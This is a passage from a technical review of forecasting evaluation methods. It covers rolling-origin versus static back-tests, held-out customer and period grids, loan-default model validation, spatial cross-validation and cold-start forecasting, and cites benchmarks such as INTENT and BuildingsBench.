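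To measure how far a ranking moved, they used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Three models make three pairs. τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by three. The displacement is $1-\tau$, averaged over the seven horizons. Suppose the static split ranks XGBoost first, SARIMA second and persistence third. At a single horizon, the possible scores include these:

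| Ranking with a rolling origin | Pairs reversed | τ | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SARIMA, persistence | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SARIMA, XGBoost, persistence | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| SARIMA, persistence, XGBoost | 2 | −1/3 | 1.33 |
| Persistence, SARIMA, XGBoost | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Two unrelated rankings would score 1 on average. The score does not show whether the winning model changes, since swapping second and third place also gives 0.67, so the researchers also counted the stations where the two procedures had different winners on at least four of the seven horizons.

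Some disagreement would arise even within one procedure, because the analyst makes choices that could easily have been different. To measure this disagreement, the researchers moved the end of the static training period by one and three months in either direction. Separately, they moved the rolling origin's refitting dates by 15 days.

| | Europe: displacement | Europe: winner changed | US: displacement | US: winner changed |
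|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static split against rolling origin | 0.801 | 35.3% | 0.772 | 31.5% |
| Rolling origin, refit dates moved | 0.230 | 4.9% | 0.237 | 6.3% |
| Static split, end of training moved | 0.072 | 0.8% | 0.065 | 1.2% |

The choice of procedure changed the winner at about a third of the stations, several times as often as the smaller choices did. The European share is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 22.1% to 47.6%, because nearby stations behave alike and so provide less independent evidence. The winner changed most often for next-day forecasts, at 47.3% of European stations.

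### Why both runs must score the same days

The comparison in the table works only because both runs are scored on the same days and horizons. In an earlier version of the check, the researchers moved the test dates along with the refitting dates, and the displacement was 0.721. This was almost as large as the difference between the two procedures, so the choice of procedure seemed to hardly matter. When they kept the test dates fixed, the displacement fell to 0.230, and the rest had come from testing on different days.

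With monthly origins over two years, each ranking rests on about 24 forecasts per horizon, so a few unusual days can reorder models with similar accuracy. Changing the test days can therefore change a ranking nearly as much as changing the procedure. A firm that compares this year's back-test of one model with last year's back-test of another has the same problem.

### Was the static model simply out of date?

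The static split may have put its models at a disadvantage by leaving the last quarter of the earlier history unused, which caused the typical gap of about 637 days mentioned earlier. The disagreement might come from old data alone.

The researchers replied by repeating the European analysis with static training data that ran right up to the test period. The average displacement fell only from 0.801 to 0.773. The score at a typical station moved by 0.073, which is less than the smallest possible change of about 0.095, produced by reversing one pair at one of the seven horizons.

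This deals with the gap before the test, but not with models becoming outdated during it. A static model still goes two years without a refit, while its rolling counterpart is refitted every month. That is part of the difference between the two procedures, so the reply only partly answers the objection. It also concerns the displacement score, not the share of stations where the winner changed.

### How far the result carries

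The researchers then fixed every detail of the method and ran it once on European stations they had set aside. The winner changed at 20.3% of 271 further background stations and at 23.1% of 520 traffic and industrial stations. Both shares are below the original 35.3%, so "between a fifth and a third" is a fairer summary than "a third".

The choice of winner was less stable with nine models than with three. With nine, the two procedures disagreed about the winner at 60.2% of the original European stations and 67.4% of the US ones. Moving only the refitting dates changed the winner at 22.8% and 27.4%, respectively. But the average displacement in Europe fell to 0.540, because weak models stayed near the bottom under both procedures while the winner varied among several good ones.

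Near-ties explain much of this. A statistical test could tell the models' accuracy apart at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and rankings moved less at those stations (0.624) than at the others (0.844). The result is compatible with Zanotti's finding that refitting less often barely changed the accuracy of most global models in retail, because a tiny change in accuracy can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models. The pollution study does not report how much accuracy a firm would lose by picking the other winner, but the results from the 3,111 series suggest that the loss would often be small.

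Elche was a poor example of the general pattern. Its displacement was 0.286, among the lowest tenth in Europe, and its winning model did not change. The reversal that the first study reported there, from XGBoost to persistence, occurred at only 0.9% of European stations. The second study used a version of the Elche data with fewer gaps, which may partly explain the different result. When the researchers filtered that version to be about as incomplete as the original, XGBoost forecast the next day less accurately than persistence, as it had in the first study.

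Running one procedure many times does not settle which model is better. The researchers averaged the rankings from up to 13 static runs or 15 rolling ones, and the two procedures still gave different winners at 33 to 38% of European stations. They also could not predict well from a series how unstable its ranking would be. They recommend repeating a comparison with a few small changes, such as moving the refit dates by a week or two, and reporting how often the winner changes. They do not call either procedure wrong. A firm that will refit its model every month has good reason to trust the rolling result.

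### Searching for a favourable split date

An analyst who can choose the split date after seeing the results can often make a method look good. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally accurate, so each has an even chance of having the smaller error in any month. If the firm commits in advance to testing on all 24 available months, the new method has a 42% chance of winning more months than it loses. If the analyst can instead start the test at any month that leaves at least twelve months of data, there are 13 possible start dates, and the new method has a 66% chance of coming out ahead for at least one of them.

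A reader who sees only the chosen date can't tell that the analyst tried twelve others. Each choice may also sound reasonable, since an analyst can always argue for starting after a price change or before a recession. An analyst can likewise try several lengths for a sliding training window and report only one. If the first forecast comes as soon as the window is full, a longer window also makes the test start later.

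*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) proposes using every window size in a wide range instead of picking one. The analyst calculates the usual statistic for comparing two methods at each size, then takes either the largest value or the average. The largest value can detect a strong advantage that appears at only a few sizes, while the average is better suited to a modest advantage at many. The threshold for significance accounts for the analyst having tried every size, so a lucky result at one size isn't judged as if it were the only one tried.

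The method also guards against the opposite mistake of missing a real advantage, which can happen with a single window size even when it is chosen in advance. A firm that doesn't want to run the formal test can still apply the idea by fixing a range of start dates and window lengths before the back-test and publishing the results for all of them.

Choosing a window for future forecasts is a different task. It is reasonable to search for the best window, as long as the search uses only the tuning origins. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, studied how accurate forecasts are when cross-validation selects the window and the relationships in the data are changing.

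## How can one test cover both later periods and unseen customers?

A test can cover both if the analyst splits the panel twice, once by date and once by customer. A split by date alone shows how a model copes with later periods. If every customer's earlier records went into training, though, it shows nothing about people who have yet to sign up. The two splits together give four test cells:

| | Training period | Later period |
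|---|---|---|
| Known customers | How closely the model fits the data it learned from | How well it forecasts present customers |
| New customers | How well it carries over to other people in the same months | How well it carries over to other people and later months at once |

Once a firm starts using a model, every forecast is for a later period, so only the right-hand column reflects how the firm will use it. The upper cell in that column covers forecasts for present customers, and the lower cell covers forecasts for people who join later. A firm that needs both kinds of forecast can weight the two errors by the share of each kind of customer it expects.

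The left-hand column is useful mainly for explaining the right-hand one. The upper cell measures only how well the model fits its training data. The lower cell also tests an easier task than real forecasting, because the model has learned from other customers' records for the same months.

In *INTENT*, Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues (2026) built a public benchmark on this plan for models that predict the next item a user will choose, such as a product or a video. They added a third split, by whether the item had appeared in training, because a bank's model must also handle shops that opened after its training ended. Their grid has seven cells rather than eight because known users' training records can't contain a new item.

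### Building the grid

The procedure extends the rolling-origin back-test:

1. Combine related accounts, such as those of one household, into groups.
2. Draw some of the groups at random and set aside all their records.
3. Choose one cutoff date for everybody.
4. Prepare the data and fit the model, using only the known customers' records up to the cutoff.
5. Forecast known and new customers, before and after the cutoff, at the same horizons. Record the errors of the model and of a baseline in all four cells.
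6. Move the cutoff forward and repeat from step 4, with the same customers still held out.

In step 5, the model may take a held-out customer's past spending as input, as it would for anyone else, as long as the analyst kept that customer's records out of the estimation. Drawing the held-out customers first ensures that nothing calculated from their records, such as an average used for rescaling, can affect the estimation.

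The held-out customers have to stay out of the training data as the cutoff moves, because a customer added at the second cutoff would be a known customer at the third. To test more customers, the analyst can divide them into five groups and run the whole procedure five times, holding out a different group each time.

A single cutoff date matters because the same events can affect many customers at once. Many tests instead hold out the last few records of each person. *Generalized Bayesian Clustering with Regression for Unaligned Longitudinal Binary Data* (2026) does this with patients' daily records in one test, splitting each record at the tenth-last tracked day, and withholds some patients completely in the other. If some patients leave a study earlier than others, the training data will include days that come after other patients' test days. This does little harm if nothing affects all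 the patients on the same date, but it can do a lot of harm with customers. For example, a customer who stopped buying in March 2024 would be tested on the previous winter, using a model trained on other customers' 2025 records.

Kvist and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of recent papers on recommending items from a user's history hold out each user's final actions. Their own benchmark instead uses the same cutoff for all users of a dataset. No single date is covered by all five datasets, so before evaluating any model, the researchers fixed a common rule for choosing each dataset's cutoff. They aim to put 80% of all records into training and accept 75 to 85%. Because they hold out 10% of users, about 89% of the records must come before the cutoff to reach 80%. Among the month or day boundaries that qualify, they use the middle one.

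Using the same rule for every dataset does not make the tests equally hard. The later period lasts 2 days in one dataset and 377 days in another, so Kvist and colleagues report its length with every result.

Each cell also needs enough customers. The benchmark ranks models only in cells with at least 1,000 users, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.012 to ±0.019 on its main score, a number between 0 and 1. The minimum is set in users rather than records because one user's records resemble each other. Suppose a firm with 1,000 customers holds out 100 of them, and average errors vary between customers with a standard deviation of $30. The 95% interval for the held-out customers' mean error is then about ±$6, so the test could easily miss a $4 difference between two models.

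### Tuning with separate customers

The analyst needs a third group of customers for choosing the model's settings. Choosing the settings on the final test customers would again make the best setting look better than it is.

Testing only on known customers causes a different problem. Suppose a model predicts each customer's spending as a general forecast plus a personal adjustment learned in training, and one setting controls how large the adjustment can be. Large adjustments may work well for known customers, but if the model relies on them, its general forecast may be poor. New customers receive only the general forecast, so an analyst who tunes the setting on known customers alone won't notice if the model predicts badly for new ones.

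A firm with 1,000 customers and 60 months of data might train on 700 customers, tune with 100 and report results on the other 200. To tune, it fits each candidate model to the 700 customers' first 36 months and scores its forecasts for months 37 to 48, for both the 700 and the 100. It then refits the chosen model to months 1 to 48 and scores its forecasts for months 49 to 60, for both the 700 and the 200.

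Kvist and colleagues apply the cutoff rule a second time inside the training period, so that every test cell has a counterpart for tuning. In *TMAML*, Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) also use separate series for training, tuning and testing. Their tuning series run one forecast horizon longer than their training series, and their test series run one horizon longer than their tuning series. This design tests only the cell with new entities in a later period, so the result can't show whether an error comes from the new entity or the new period.

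### Keeping related accounts together

If a wife's account is in the training data and her husband's is in the test, the model has already learned a lot about their household. Suppose 30 of 100 held-out accounts share a household with a training account, and the mean error is $20 for those 30 and $40 for the rest. The mean error over all 100 is $34, which is $6 too low for a customer whose household is new to the firm. If many of next year's new customers will be relatives of present ones, the firm may want the mean error for each group, which it can get by scoring the two groups separately.

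The same problem arises with companies and their subsidiaries. In slides from a 2006 workshop on models of company default, OCC (2006), the US regulator of national banks, listed cases dropped from a dataset. When a parent company and its subsidiary had both defaulted, only the parent was kept. The Basel Framework, a set of international banking rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), requires banks to rate each legal entity separately and to have a policy for entities in a connected group. A bank can meet both requirements and still keep the whole group on one side of the split.

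Weather stations or shops may be connected because they are near each other, so the groups can be blocks of neighbouring locations, like those Oliveira and colleagues used.

### Reading the differences between cells

Let $E$ be the mean error in a cell. Two differences are especially useful:

$$\text{cost of time} = E(\text{new, later}) - E(\text{new, earlier})$$

$$\text{cost of novelty} = E(\text{new, later}) - E(\text{known, later})$$

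This example uses invented mean absolute errors, in dollars per customer per month. The baseline forecasts that each customer will spend the same amount as in the previous month.

| | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Model, known customers | 12 | 27 |
| Model, new customers | 20 | 32 |
| Baseline, known customers | 30 | 39 |
| Baseline, new customers | 30 | 39 |

The error for new customers rises by 32 − 20 = $12 over time, and in the later period it is 32 − 27 = $5 higher than the error for known customers. The error for known customers rises by $15, from $12 to $27, but the $12 was measured on data that the model was fitted to. Part of that rise therefore comes from losing the advantage of familiar data and would have appeared even if nothing had changed over time. Kvist and colleagues measure the effect of time on new users for this reason. *Drift Happens* (2026), which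 compares how well different kinds of neural network hold up over time, sets aside 30% of the cases from every period and uses those from the training periods as the reference for measuring later decline.

The error for new customers in the later period has to be measured directly, because it can't be calculated from the other three cells. If the two effects added up, the error would be 27 + 20 − 12 = $35 instead of $32.

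The model's error rose by $12 in the later period, from $20 to $32. Customers may have become harder for any method to forecast, the model may have gone out of date, or both. The baseline helps to separate these causes because it has no fitted parameters to go out of date. Its error rose by 30%, from $30 to $39. The same proportional rise would have taken the model's error to $26. By this estimate, the harder period accounts for $6 of the model's $12 rise, and the model going out of date accounts for the other $6.

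The division is only approximate. If the analyst subtracts dollars instead of comparing proportions, the harder period accounts for $9 and the model for $3. Proportions make more sense if errors grow with spending, for instance through inflation. The choice of baseline also matters, since a period can be hard for one simple forecast and easy for another. By either calculation, the model lost some of its lead over the baseline, which the model's errors alone could not have shown. On three of the five datasets in the benchmark by Kvist and colleagues, a similar baseline lost between 21 and 64% of its score after the cutoff, so much of the models' loss there came from changes in people's behaviour.

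The baseline also provides a check on the comparison between known and new customers. Because it was never fitted to any customer, its error should be about the same for both groups if the draw was random. Suppose its error had been $39 for known customers and $46 for new ones. The model's error would then be about 0.7 times the baseline's in both groups, and the model's extra $5 of error on new customers would probably mean only that they were harder to forecast.

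How much forecast error should increase for unseen customers depends on the model. A model that learns a separate coefficient for each customer can lose accuracy on new ones, while a model that applies the same function to every customer's history may lose almost none. *INTENT* states that its split between users remains untested because none of its four reference models has a parameter for individual users.

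Seasonality and history length can distort the comparison between periods. If the later period covers only November and December, the analyst should compare it with earlier Novembers and Decembers. Held-out customers will also have longer histories by the later period, which may improve their forecasts and hide some of the accuracy lost over time. Giving the model only the latest twelve months of each history in both periods removes that difference.

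### Three kinds of new customer

Some customers are new to the model but not to the firm. They include most held-out customers, as well as people who joined after the last refit and have since made many purchases. The model can take their histories as input even though it was not trained on them. Kvist and colleagues test users like this, since they score a user's action only if the same user has an earlier one.

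Other customers have almost no history. Forecasting them is the cold-start problem, and Janssens and colleagues define it by the amount of history available, in blocks as long as the forecast horizon $H$. With no blocks, the forecast for entity $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_{i,\,t:t+H} = f(x_{i,\,t:t+H},\ s_i)$$

where $s_i$ stands for fixed attributes, such as a customer's segment or a product's family, and $x$ for inputs known in advance, such as the calendar. After $k$ blocks, the model also has the entity's own past values $y$ and other records $z$ from those $k$ blocks:

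$$\hat{y}_{i,\,t+kH:t+(k+1)H} = f(y_{i,\,t:t+kH},\ z_{i,\,t:t+kH},\ x_{i,\,t:t+(k+1)H},\ s_i)$$

With a three-month horizon, $k=2$ means six months of purchases. Reporting the error for each $k$ shows how quickly forecasts improve as customers stay longer.

At $k=0$ a customer has no history, so a baseline has no last month to repeat. In that case, Janssens and colleagues use a baseline that pools the values of all the training series, and they switch to the entity's own history as soon as there is any. For a customer with no history, even the baseline therefore depends on the training data, which makes it a less clear check on whether errors come from the period or the model.

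New customers may also come from a different population. A firm that opens in another country or starts advertising to students will attract people unlike those in its records, and a long history for each of them may not help if the model has learned the wrong patterns. Lenders check for such changes with a stability index, as Castermans, Martens and colleagues (2017), in *An Overview and Framework for PD Backtesting and Benchmarking*, explain. They sort people into $m$ classes and calculate

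$$SI = \sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i - O_i)\ln\frac{R_i}{O_i}$$

where $R_i$ is the share of the original population in class $i$ and $O_i$ the share of the present one. By common rules of thumb, a value up to 0.1 means no significant shift, and one above 0.25 means a major shift.

The researchers warn that these limits may be too rigid, and their own illustration shows why. It sorts borrowers by how late their payments are:

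| Days late | Original population | Present population |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | 85% | 78% |
| 8 to under 90 | 12% | 14% |
| 90 or more | 3% | 8% |

The index is only 0.058, although the share of borrowers at least 90 days late has more than doubled. Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, point out that the index can reveal a change in the population but can't guarantee that predictions will follow defaults as closely as before. People may look the same as last year's customers on paper but behave differently.

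### Holding out customers by joining date

A random holdout draws from the people already in the firm's records, so it tests the model on customers who resemble the training customers. Next year's new customers may differ. They will have short histories, and a different advertisement or price may have attracted them. Many of them will also soon leave, while the firm's old customers are the ones who stayed. The holdout error may understate the error for new customers, or overstate it if, for instance, they spend less and so produce smaller errors in dollars.

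Shortening the histories of old customers solves only part of the problem. Janssens and colleagues built their cold-start tests from existing data on shop sales and electricity use, and limited how much of each test series the model could use. They scored forecasts on the last stretch of each series, so the tests treated a product that may have been on sale for years as if it had just been launched. Sales in the product's first weeks might have looked quite different.

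The firm can get closer to its real task by holding out everyone who joined after a certain date. It trains on earlier customers and forecasts the later ones from their first months onwards. It can still hold out some earlier customers at random, and comparing the groups over the same months then shows where the errors come from. In this example, the numbers are again invented:

| Customers scored in the later period | Mean absolute error |
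|---|---|
| Known customers | $27 |
| Earlier customers held out at random, full history | $32 |
| The same held-out customers, all but two months of history hidden | $39 |
| Customers who joined after the cutoff, two months of history | $43 |

Being absent from training adds $5 to the error, and having little history adds another $7. The last $4 arises because the arrivals are a different group of people and because anyone may behave differently in their first months. The random holdout alone would have put the error for new arrivals at $32, $11 too low. The firm should also calculate the baseline for each row, in case the arrivals are simply harder to forecast.

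Arrivals have no records from the training period, so they can't be used to measure how much forecasting a later period adds to the error. They also differ from a random holdout when the cutoff moves forward, because people who joined after the first cutoff may enter the training data at the second, as they would in the firm's own work, and the next arrivals become the new unseen customers.

Testing on several such groups is better than testing on one. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) split people at the median joining date to see whether a model would work across the two periods. It had only one late group to test on, so the results were much noisier than those from repeated random splits, and the researchers treated them as a rough check. They expected accuracy to improve if the model could learn from several groups of arrivals.

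### Scattered gaps

Some analysts hold out single cells scattered across the panel, such as one customer's June and another's October. Like any random split, this tests how well a model fills gaps. That is useful if records are missing, but it is a poor test of how well the model forecasts later periods or unseen customers.

The method suits other purposes, such as testing Meridian, Google's software for estimating how advertising affects sales in different regions. The documentation page *Holdout observations (train and test split)* recommends spreading the held-out observations about evenly over regions and periods, because the model needs some data from each to estimate regional and seasonal effects. Meridian ignores the sales figures in the held-out observations but still uses the advertising figures, because advertising in one week can affect sales in the next.

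The same page advises against holding out a long block at the end to measure forecast error. Meridian estimates trend and season from data near a series of points in time, and holding out a long block would leave some of those points without nearby data. Google says the software isn't designed to forecast sales. A good score on scattered cells can help a firm choose between versions of such a model, but it isn't evidence that any of them can forecast.

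### Testing models of loan default

Lenders face both problems at once because they build a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, then use it in later years on a changing set of borrowers. They usually call borrowers who were not in the training data "out-of-sample" and later periods "out-of-time".

Stein's *Benchmarking default prediction models* sets out a way to validate these models that is meant to hold up both when conditions change between periods and when the mix of firms in the sample changes. Stein distinguishes calibration, or how well predicted default rates match actual ones, from power, or how well the model separates firms that default from those that don't. Measures of either can mislead if the tester ignores where the sample came from. In Stein's empirical examples, the effects of sample selection and variability were severe enough to undermine a test's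 conclusions.

Sample variability is a serious problem because defaults are rare. In the data of Castermans and colleagues, each year from 2000 to 2006 had about 5,000 borrowers but only 97 to 123 defaults. The accuracy ratio, a measure of power on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, varied from 0.75 to 0.83 over those years, so a test on a single later year could have given either figure.

The Basel rules now require banks that use statistical models to rate borrowers to run both out-of-time and out-of-sample tests. The rules also require the training data to represent the bank's actual borrowers. The passage on testing does not specify how to combine the two tests, so a bank could test held-out borrowers from the training years, then test a later year that mostly contains borrowers from the training data, and never measure the error for new borrowers in a later year.

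Recent studies often use the later test as a check on the earlier one. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), all three models separated defaulters from other borrowers somewhat less well in a later sample than in a test sample from the training period, but the models ranked in the same order. *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (2026) re-estimated its models on earlier data as the cutoff moved forward and tested them on successive later years. Adding a measure of financial stress taken from companies' annual reports raised the score from 0.842 to 0.888, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A later year generally includes both firms from the training data and firms that are new to the model, so filling the grid requires scoring the two groups separately.

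Yoshida and colleagues studied a choice much like the one between local and global models. Using monthly data on about 200,000 loans to small businesses from 425 Brazilian financial institutions, they compared models fitted to one bank's loans with models fitted to the whole system's. The single-bank models did better on the data used to fit them, but not consistently in later periods. The model with the better fit was also more accurate later in only 26 of 48 comparisons, when chance alone would give 24 on average. A method that simulated defaults from the models' average predictions picked the better later model in 34. The comparisons covered six banks over the same eight months, so they provide less evidence than 48 independent trials would.

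## What have tests on unseen customers, places and products found?

Models tested on customers, places or products that were not in their training data have lost between almost none and most of their accuracy. The loss tends to be small when a model has been trained on thousands of others and can use the new one's own history. It can be large when the new one has no history, or when the model has learned to recognise particular customers, places or products instead of learning what they have in common.

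Some comparisons of forecasting methods leave out new entities. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, used data from a large retailer in South-East Europe, where about 10% of the products in the later period were new. They scored their tree-based models only on series with data in both periods, and their neural networks only on series with at least 730 training values. The retailer therefore can't use their results to judge how well any of these models would forecast sales of a new product.

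### New users, later periods and new items

Kvist and colleagues measured how much worse predictions were for new users and for later periods in the same test. Their benchmark, INTENT, uses the seven-cell grid described earlier. They examined 59 families of public datasets and kept five: Amazon purchases of home and kitchen goods, H&M clothing purchases, activity in an online shop (REES46), and two records of video watching (KuaiRand and MicroLens). They rejected 19 families because these lacked calendar times that put all events in order. The largest public bank dataset, with 950 million transactions, was among them because its publisher had added random noise to the dates to protect clients.

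The task is to predict which item a user will choose next. A model scores only if the chosen item is among its top ten predictions, and it scores more the higher the item ranks. The researchers compared four models. Repeat-last predicts that the user will choose the previous item again. The popularity model combines the user's past choices with everyone's choices during training. SASRec is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and uses a user's last 50 events to rank the items that appeared in training. SASRec-F also uses words from each item's description, such as its title and brand, so it can rank items that appeared later.

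SASRec was the best of the four for known users choosing familiar items after the cutoff, on every dataset. On H&M it scored 3.4 out of 100, twice as much as the popularity model. Its score changed as follows:

| Change in the test | Effect on SASRec's score |
|---|---|
| New users instead of known ones, after the cutoff | Within 4% on all five datasets |
| After the cutoff instead of before, for new users and familiar items | Down 25 to 68% |
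| New items instead of familiar ones | Down to zero |

Much of the loss over time came from changes in what users did, since repeat-last, which can't go out of date, also lost accuracy on Amazon, H&M and REES46. On Amazon, repeat-last kept only 36% of its score while SASRec kept 73%, so SASRec still worked fairly well after the change. On H&M, repeat-last kept 71% and SASRec 59%, which suggests that SASRec had also become outdated. KuaiRand's later period lasts only two days, but the popularity model kept just 8% of its score there, while repeat-last's score did not change significantly. The researchers think users had moved on to different videos.

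SASRec scored zero on new items because it cannot rank an item that was missing from training. Repeat-last did best on new items in four of the five datasets, because users sometimes choose a new item more than once. The exception was MicroLens, which has the richest item descriptions. For known users there, SASRec-F did slightly better on new items than on familiar ones. On H&M and REES46, SASRec-F's score on new items was only 10% and 4%, respectively, of its score on familiar ones. Although SASRec-F can rank new items, it scored 7 to 66% below SASRec on familiar items after the cutoff.

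The zeros aren't a concern for a firm that forecasts spending, because a model doesn't need to have seen a dollar amount before to predict it. The 4% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because none of the four models learns anything about individual users. It shows only that the new users resembled the known ones, which is expected when users are drawn at random.

### Places without measurements

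Environmental scientists often have measurements from a few places and use models to estimate values everywhere else. *Improving performance of spatio-temporal machine learning models using forward feature selection* (Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues, 2018) tested such models on air temperature in Antarctica and soil moisture on an American research farm. It compared random cross-validation with tests that left out all the data from some locations. The table gives the R² of each model, and its last column shows the result after the researchers removed unhelpful predictors.

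| | Random split | Whole locations left out | Locations left out, fewer predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic air temperature | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Soil moisture | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The researchers blame the gap on misleading variables. A predictor can be misleading if it identifies the location. Suppose 20 weather stations are all at different elevations, and the one at 1,240 metres averages −18°C. After a random split, that station has readings in both the training and the test data. A flexible model can learn that 1,240 metres means about −18°C, without learning how temperature depends on elevation, and it will predict the station's test readings well. It will also predict about −18°C for a new station at 1,250 metres, even if that station is across the continent and far colder. Latitude, longitude and soil type can identify a location in the same way.

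Customer data contain similar predictors. Only one customer may have a particular combination of date of birth and postcode, so a model could use the combination to memorise that customer's average spending. Janssens and colleagues' software required them to give their model an identifier for each series. They reduced the model's internal representation of each identifier to a single number to stop the model from memorising individual series.

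Meyer and colleagues used forward feature selection to find the misleading predictors. It tries every pair of predictors, keeps the best pair, and then adds one predictor at a time as long as the predictions for left-out places improve. A random split would work poorly here, because predictors that identify locations improve the score on it.

*Introduction to CAST* (Meyer and Ludwig, 2026), a tutorial for software that runs these tests, shows that a test can also be too hard. Its example predicts the number of plant species at 703 sites in South America. With random splits, the test sites are only a few hundred metres from the nearest training site, and R² is 0.67. If whole countries are left out, the test sites are further from the training data than most of the continent is. The tutorial therefore chooses test sets whose distances from the training sites match those of the places to be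 mapped, which gives an R² of 0.43. Keeping only four of the eleven predictors raises this to 0.46, but the tutorial chose those four using the same test sets, so some of the gain may be luck. Similarly, a firm's held-out customers should differ from its training customers about as much as next year's customers will.

These studies estimated values at places with no measurements, and did not forecast later periods. Prediction is much easier when the model also receives the recent history of the new customer, place or product.

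### Unseen buildings

In *BuildingsBench*, Emami, Sahu and Graf (2023) tested whether a model could forecast electricity use in buildings that were not in its training data, given one week of hourly readings from each. They trained transformers on 900,000 simulated American buildings, then forecast the next day's consumption in 970 real commercial buildings and 953 real homes. They divided each building's root mean squared error by its average consumption and reported the median across buildings.

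| | Commercial buildings | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the same hour over the past seven days | 16.7% | 77.9% |
| Large transformer, no training on the building | 13.3% | 79.3% |

The transformer beat the simple average for commercial buildings but not for homes. Emami and colleagues point out that household consumption depends more on the occupants' behavior and the weather. The simulated occupants were also more predictable than real ones, so the training data resembled real homes less closely than it did real commercial buildings.

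In a second test, on 100 buildings of each type, the researchers made six months of each building's own data available for training. For commercial buildings, LightGBM trained only on those six months had an error of 16.0%, and a transformer trained the same way had an error of 37.2%. A transformer trained only on other buildings had an error of 13.0%, and further training on the six months barely improved it. Training on many other buildings therefore gave more accurate forecasts for commercial buildings than training on half a year of the building's own data. For homes, the further training reduced the transformer's error from 79.4% to 77.2%, slightly below the simple average's 78.5%.

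BuildingsBench can't show how much accuracy a model loses on new buildings, because every real building was new to the transformers before the further training. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, did make that comparison, using data from the Texas power grid. They trained models on 2017 data and tested day-ahead forecasts on months from 2018, both for the sites used in training and for sites they had left out. Since both groups were tested in a later period, the difference between them is the cost of novelty. The errors below are mean absolute errors as a percentage of each series' peak:

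| Model | Demand, known zones | Demand, unseen zones | Solar, known sites | Solar, unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 2.86 | 3.03 | 3.78 | 4.91 |
| TimesFM | 2.82 | 3.11 | 3.71 | 4.73 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 3.18 | 3.71 | 3.91 | 6.11 |
| PatchTST | 3.21 | 5.22 | 4.18 | 6.76 |
| LSTM | 3.76 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 12.35 |

Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM are foundation models, which their developers had trained on billions of values from many fields before Za'ter and Hodge trained them further on Texas data. The other three models learned from the Texas data alone. The LSTM, an older type of neural network, had a 66% larger error in unseen demand zones, while Chronos-Bolt's error was only 6% larger.

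The unseen solar and wind sites were all in the north-east of the grid, so they may have been harder to forecast, but the study has no simple baseline to check this. Every model faced the same sites, though, so their difficulty can't explain why the LSTM lost so much more accuracy than Chronos-Bolt. All the models could use a site's recent values, as SASRec could use a new user's history. A likely reason for the larger losses is that the models had few entities to learn from. The Texas grid has only eight demand zones, while the smallest dataset in INTENT has about 24,000 known users.

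TimesFM, which had earlier been trained on data from other fields, had an error of 7.77% for demand before any training on Texas data. After training on some of the Texas zones, its error in the others was 3.11%. The two figures may not cover the same zones, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training on data from similar places helped a great deal.

Each of these zones combines the demand of many consumers, so the small losses may not carry over to single homes or offices. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) is closer to that case, though it covers only one commercial building. The researchers further trained Chronos on three months of data from part of the second floor, then tested it on the third and fourth floors, which serve different purposes. Its point forecasts there were more accurate than those of a Temporal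 Fusion Transformer.

### Forecasting with little or no history

A new product or customer has no sales history at first and then a short one. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) treats forecasting before launch and forecasting soon after it as two stages of one problem. Researchers often simulate the first stage by hiding the history of existing products or customers, and they have to give the model other information instead.

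Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *RAID*, replaced the history with a text description. Their method finds existing items with similar descriptions and averages the shapes of their sales curves. A small neural network then predicts the new item's sales level, and a final step adds the uncertainty around the forecast. They compared it with ten other methods on nine datasets, mostly of retail sales:

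| Method | Average rank with history | Average rank without history |
|---|---|---|
| RAID | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| LightGBM | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| TimesFM | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Chronos | 3.8 | 7.8 |

The two foundation models were bound to do worse than RAID, since they received an empty history and cannot use descriptions. LightGBM is a fairer comparison because it had the same descriptions as RAID, and its errors were close to RAID's. Comparing error sizes between the two tests is risky. RAID's error was lower without history on four of the nine datasets, so the items in the two tests were probably not equally hard to forecast.

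A product's description is a poor guide to how much of it people will buy. Arunkumar and colleagues cite two Amazon speakers, the Echo Dot and its children's edition, whose descriptions are almost the same but whose weekly sales differ by a factor of 112. When they gave descriptions of electronics to GPT-4o, an older language model, it overestimated weekly sales about 119-fold. The typical forecast from another older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 173 times true sales to about half of true sales when the sales of five similar items were added to the prompt.

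*TopoPrimer* (Zetlin, Moharreri and Safi, 2026), a paper from Apple, tested forecasts for 40,324 series of newly launched items, using company data that the researchers can't release. Each model received 52 weeks of zeros in place of a history. The mean absolute error of an ordinary transformer was 1.887 at launch and fell to 1.535 after three weeks of sales. The researchers also gave the transformer information about how all the series move together and where the new item belongs among them, which they estimated from related items. With this information, the error at launch was 1.395, lower than the ordinary transformer's error three weeks later. Part of the difference may come from the way they hid the history, because a year of zeros could also describe an old item that nobody buys.

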